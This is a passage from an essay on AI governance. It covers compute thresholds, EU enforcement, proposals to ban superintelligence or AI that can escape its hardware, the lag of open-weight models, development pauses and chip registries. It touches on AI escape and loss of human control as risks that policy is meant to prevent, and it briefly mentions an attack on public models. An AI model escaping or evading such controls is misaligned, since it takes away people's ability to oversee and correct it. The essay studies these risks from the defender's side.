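These limits are partly guesswork. The Commission's working paper had suggested 10²² operations for a general-purpose model, a tenth of the final figure. Aguirre's limit of 10²⁰ operations a second for running a system is high if the aim is to stay near human ability. By Carlsmith's middle estimate of the brain's computing power, it is enough to match 100,000 brains.

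These compute thresholds are rough caps on capability, and they can't replace a cap on cognitive operations because they don't measure what kind of reasoning a model does. The models that Kantamneni and Tegmark found adding numbers on a helix were all trained with far fewer than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, while a large system built entirely from readable parts could use far more.

A compute ceiling also weakens every year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a 10²⁵-operation model two years later with about 1.25 × 10²⁴ operations, which would put the new model below the threshold. To keep covering models of the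 same ability, the regulator would have to divide the threshold by eight every two years. Before long the rule would cover small companies and then universities. The AI Act lets the Commission revise its threshold as algorithms improve, but each revision would bring in developers with less money and less dangerous models.

Later changes to a model are another gap. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties. The guidelines' indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. By the 2023 survey's figures, a modification could use less than a hundredth of that compute and still improve the model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and the company that made it would probably have no new duties.

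Europe has given its regulator some power. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million since 2 August 2026. In July, Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff. That may be enough to check reports of training compute, but it would be a very small team for working out how even one large model reasons.

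Inspectors inside a company could learn more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that AI companies give independent evaluators roughly the access an employee has, and says that Anthropic, which he runs, has begun working with some. Evaluators with that access could check what a company removed from its training data, whether it rewarded readable reasoning, and how much computation its model does between written tokens. They could then confirm that the developer had followed a procedure meant to keep the model's steps understandable, but not that the procedure had worked.

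### What governments have been asked to do

Proposals to bind every developer mostly call for capability ceilings or more disclosure. *A Narrow Path* (2024), published by ControlAI, the group that Leahy later joined, is one of the most detailed. It would ban the building of superintelligence for 20 years. It would also ban AI systems that can escape the computers they run on or that improve other AI systems, and would use licences to limit how generally intelligent a system may be. A treaty would extend these rules to other countries. No government has adopted the plan.

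In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Aguirre co-founded, published a much shorter statement. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, both signed it. The statement is not binding, and it would be hard to enforce because it gives no threshold or method of inspection.

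A month later, MIRI researchers tried to work out how a limit could be enforced. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would restrict the scale of AI training and ban research that leads towards superintelligence, while people kept using existing safe applications. Much of the plan concerns verification, because the countries don't trust each other. The agreement would also ban research that makes it harder to verify, in an attempt to deal with better algorithms that make a threshold on training less effective. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

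Britain's proposal is milder and has a government behind it. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents.
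- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The compact would require openness and outside checks, but as described it neither bans superintelligence nor limits compute. An operation cap might help a developer meet the first guardrail, but so might any other method of keeping people in control. Britain hopes to reach agreement during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that dedicated British legislation must wait until after that.

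In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development, which they said the world lacks. Amodei wants a slower pace but calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) would rather pause as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If the talks failed, he would want development to resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

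None of these plans would limit the kinds of reasoning steps a system may use. A treaty between rivals needs something that inspectors from both sides can measure and agree on, and they would have trouble agreeing on whether a mathematician could have followed a particular step in a proof.

### A lead of about three months

A rule that binds only the leading companies may not last long. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each major open-weight model's score on a common index and found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

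These gaps change quickly. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and the gap then grew by a day each day because no better open model had appeared. Three earlier open-weight releases that Raschka lists were 71, 95 and 130 days behind at launch. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the gap at 4.4 months, based on how long a task each kind of model can complete. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the real gap is longer.

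If only the leading companies stopped at today's level, the world might therefore have downloadable models at that level by spring. That assumes the followers could keep up their pace. Some of their progress probably depends on the leaders' ideas and outputs, so the halt might slow them too. It wouldn't stop them, and once they passed the ceiling, nobody could recall the models they had released.

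Anthropic's recent delay is the closest thing to a test of one company holding back. The company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. In the announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

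The six-week delay was nearly half as long as the open-weight gap, but Lifland's group modelled it as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic delayed one training run and let other research continue, so discoveries made in the meantime could improve the later run. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, and one of StanislavKrym's readers pointed out that Anthropic had also moved a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. The delay may still have been worthwhile, because Anthropic wanted the time for security and alignment and got six weeks for that work, however little the delay slowed the field.

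A rule that applies to every new model seems to produce a longer delay. Amodei suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of very wide ranges, and they are based on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day version as an experiment. If it applied throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four.

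### Counting chips

The best hope for enforcing a worldwide ceiling is to control hardware, because frontier models need an enormous amount of it and very few companies can make it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms, which anybody can copy and hide on a laptop, because officials can count, track and withhold physical chips. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest patterns. A few governments could therefore require every large buyer to register its chips and report what it does with them.

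Aguirre's training limit is 10²⁷ operations. A high-end chip from 2022 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that capacity, so reaching the limit would take 100,000 such chips about 290 days. They would draw more than 100 megawatts, so a developer would struggle to hide the building or its electricity use. Newer chips are faster, but a run of that size would still be hard to conceal from a government that was looking for it.

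Some chips do get past controls, though. Constantin reports that in July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. If the accusation is true, export controls failed to keep those chips from the company that now makes the best open-weight model. An international register would be stricter, since it would cover chips in every member country, not only those crossing a border, but it would need China's agreement. Amodei's essay mentions a new hotline between Washington and Beijing for reporting AI incidents, which is a start, but reporting an accident is much easier than letting a rival's inspectors into a data centre.

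Counting chips would not stop people from modifying models that are already public. O'Brien and colleagues needed two chips and 17 hours for their attack, and no register could track equipment on that scale. New models would also become harder to detect. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, a result that takes 100,000 chips today will take about 1,600 of the same chips in four years. Inspectors would then be looking for a few rooms in an ordinary data centre instead of a facility large enough to be a power station's biggest customer.
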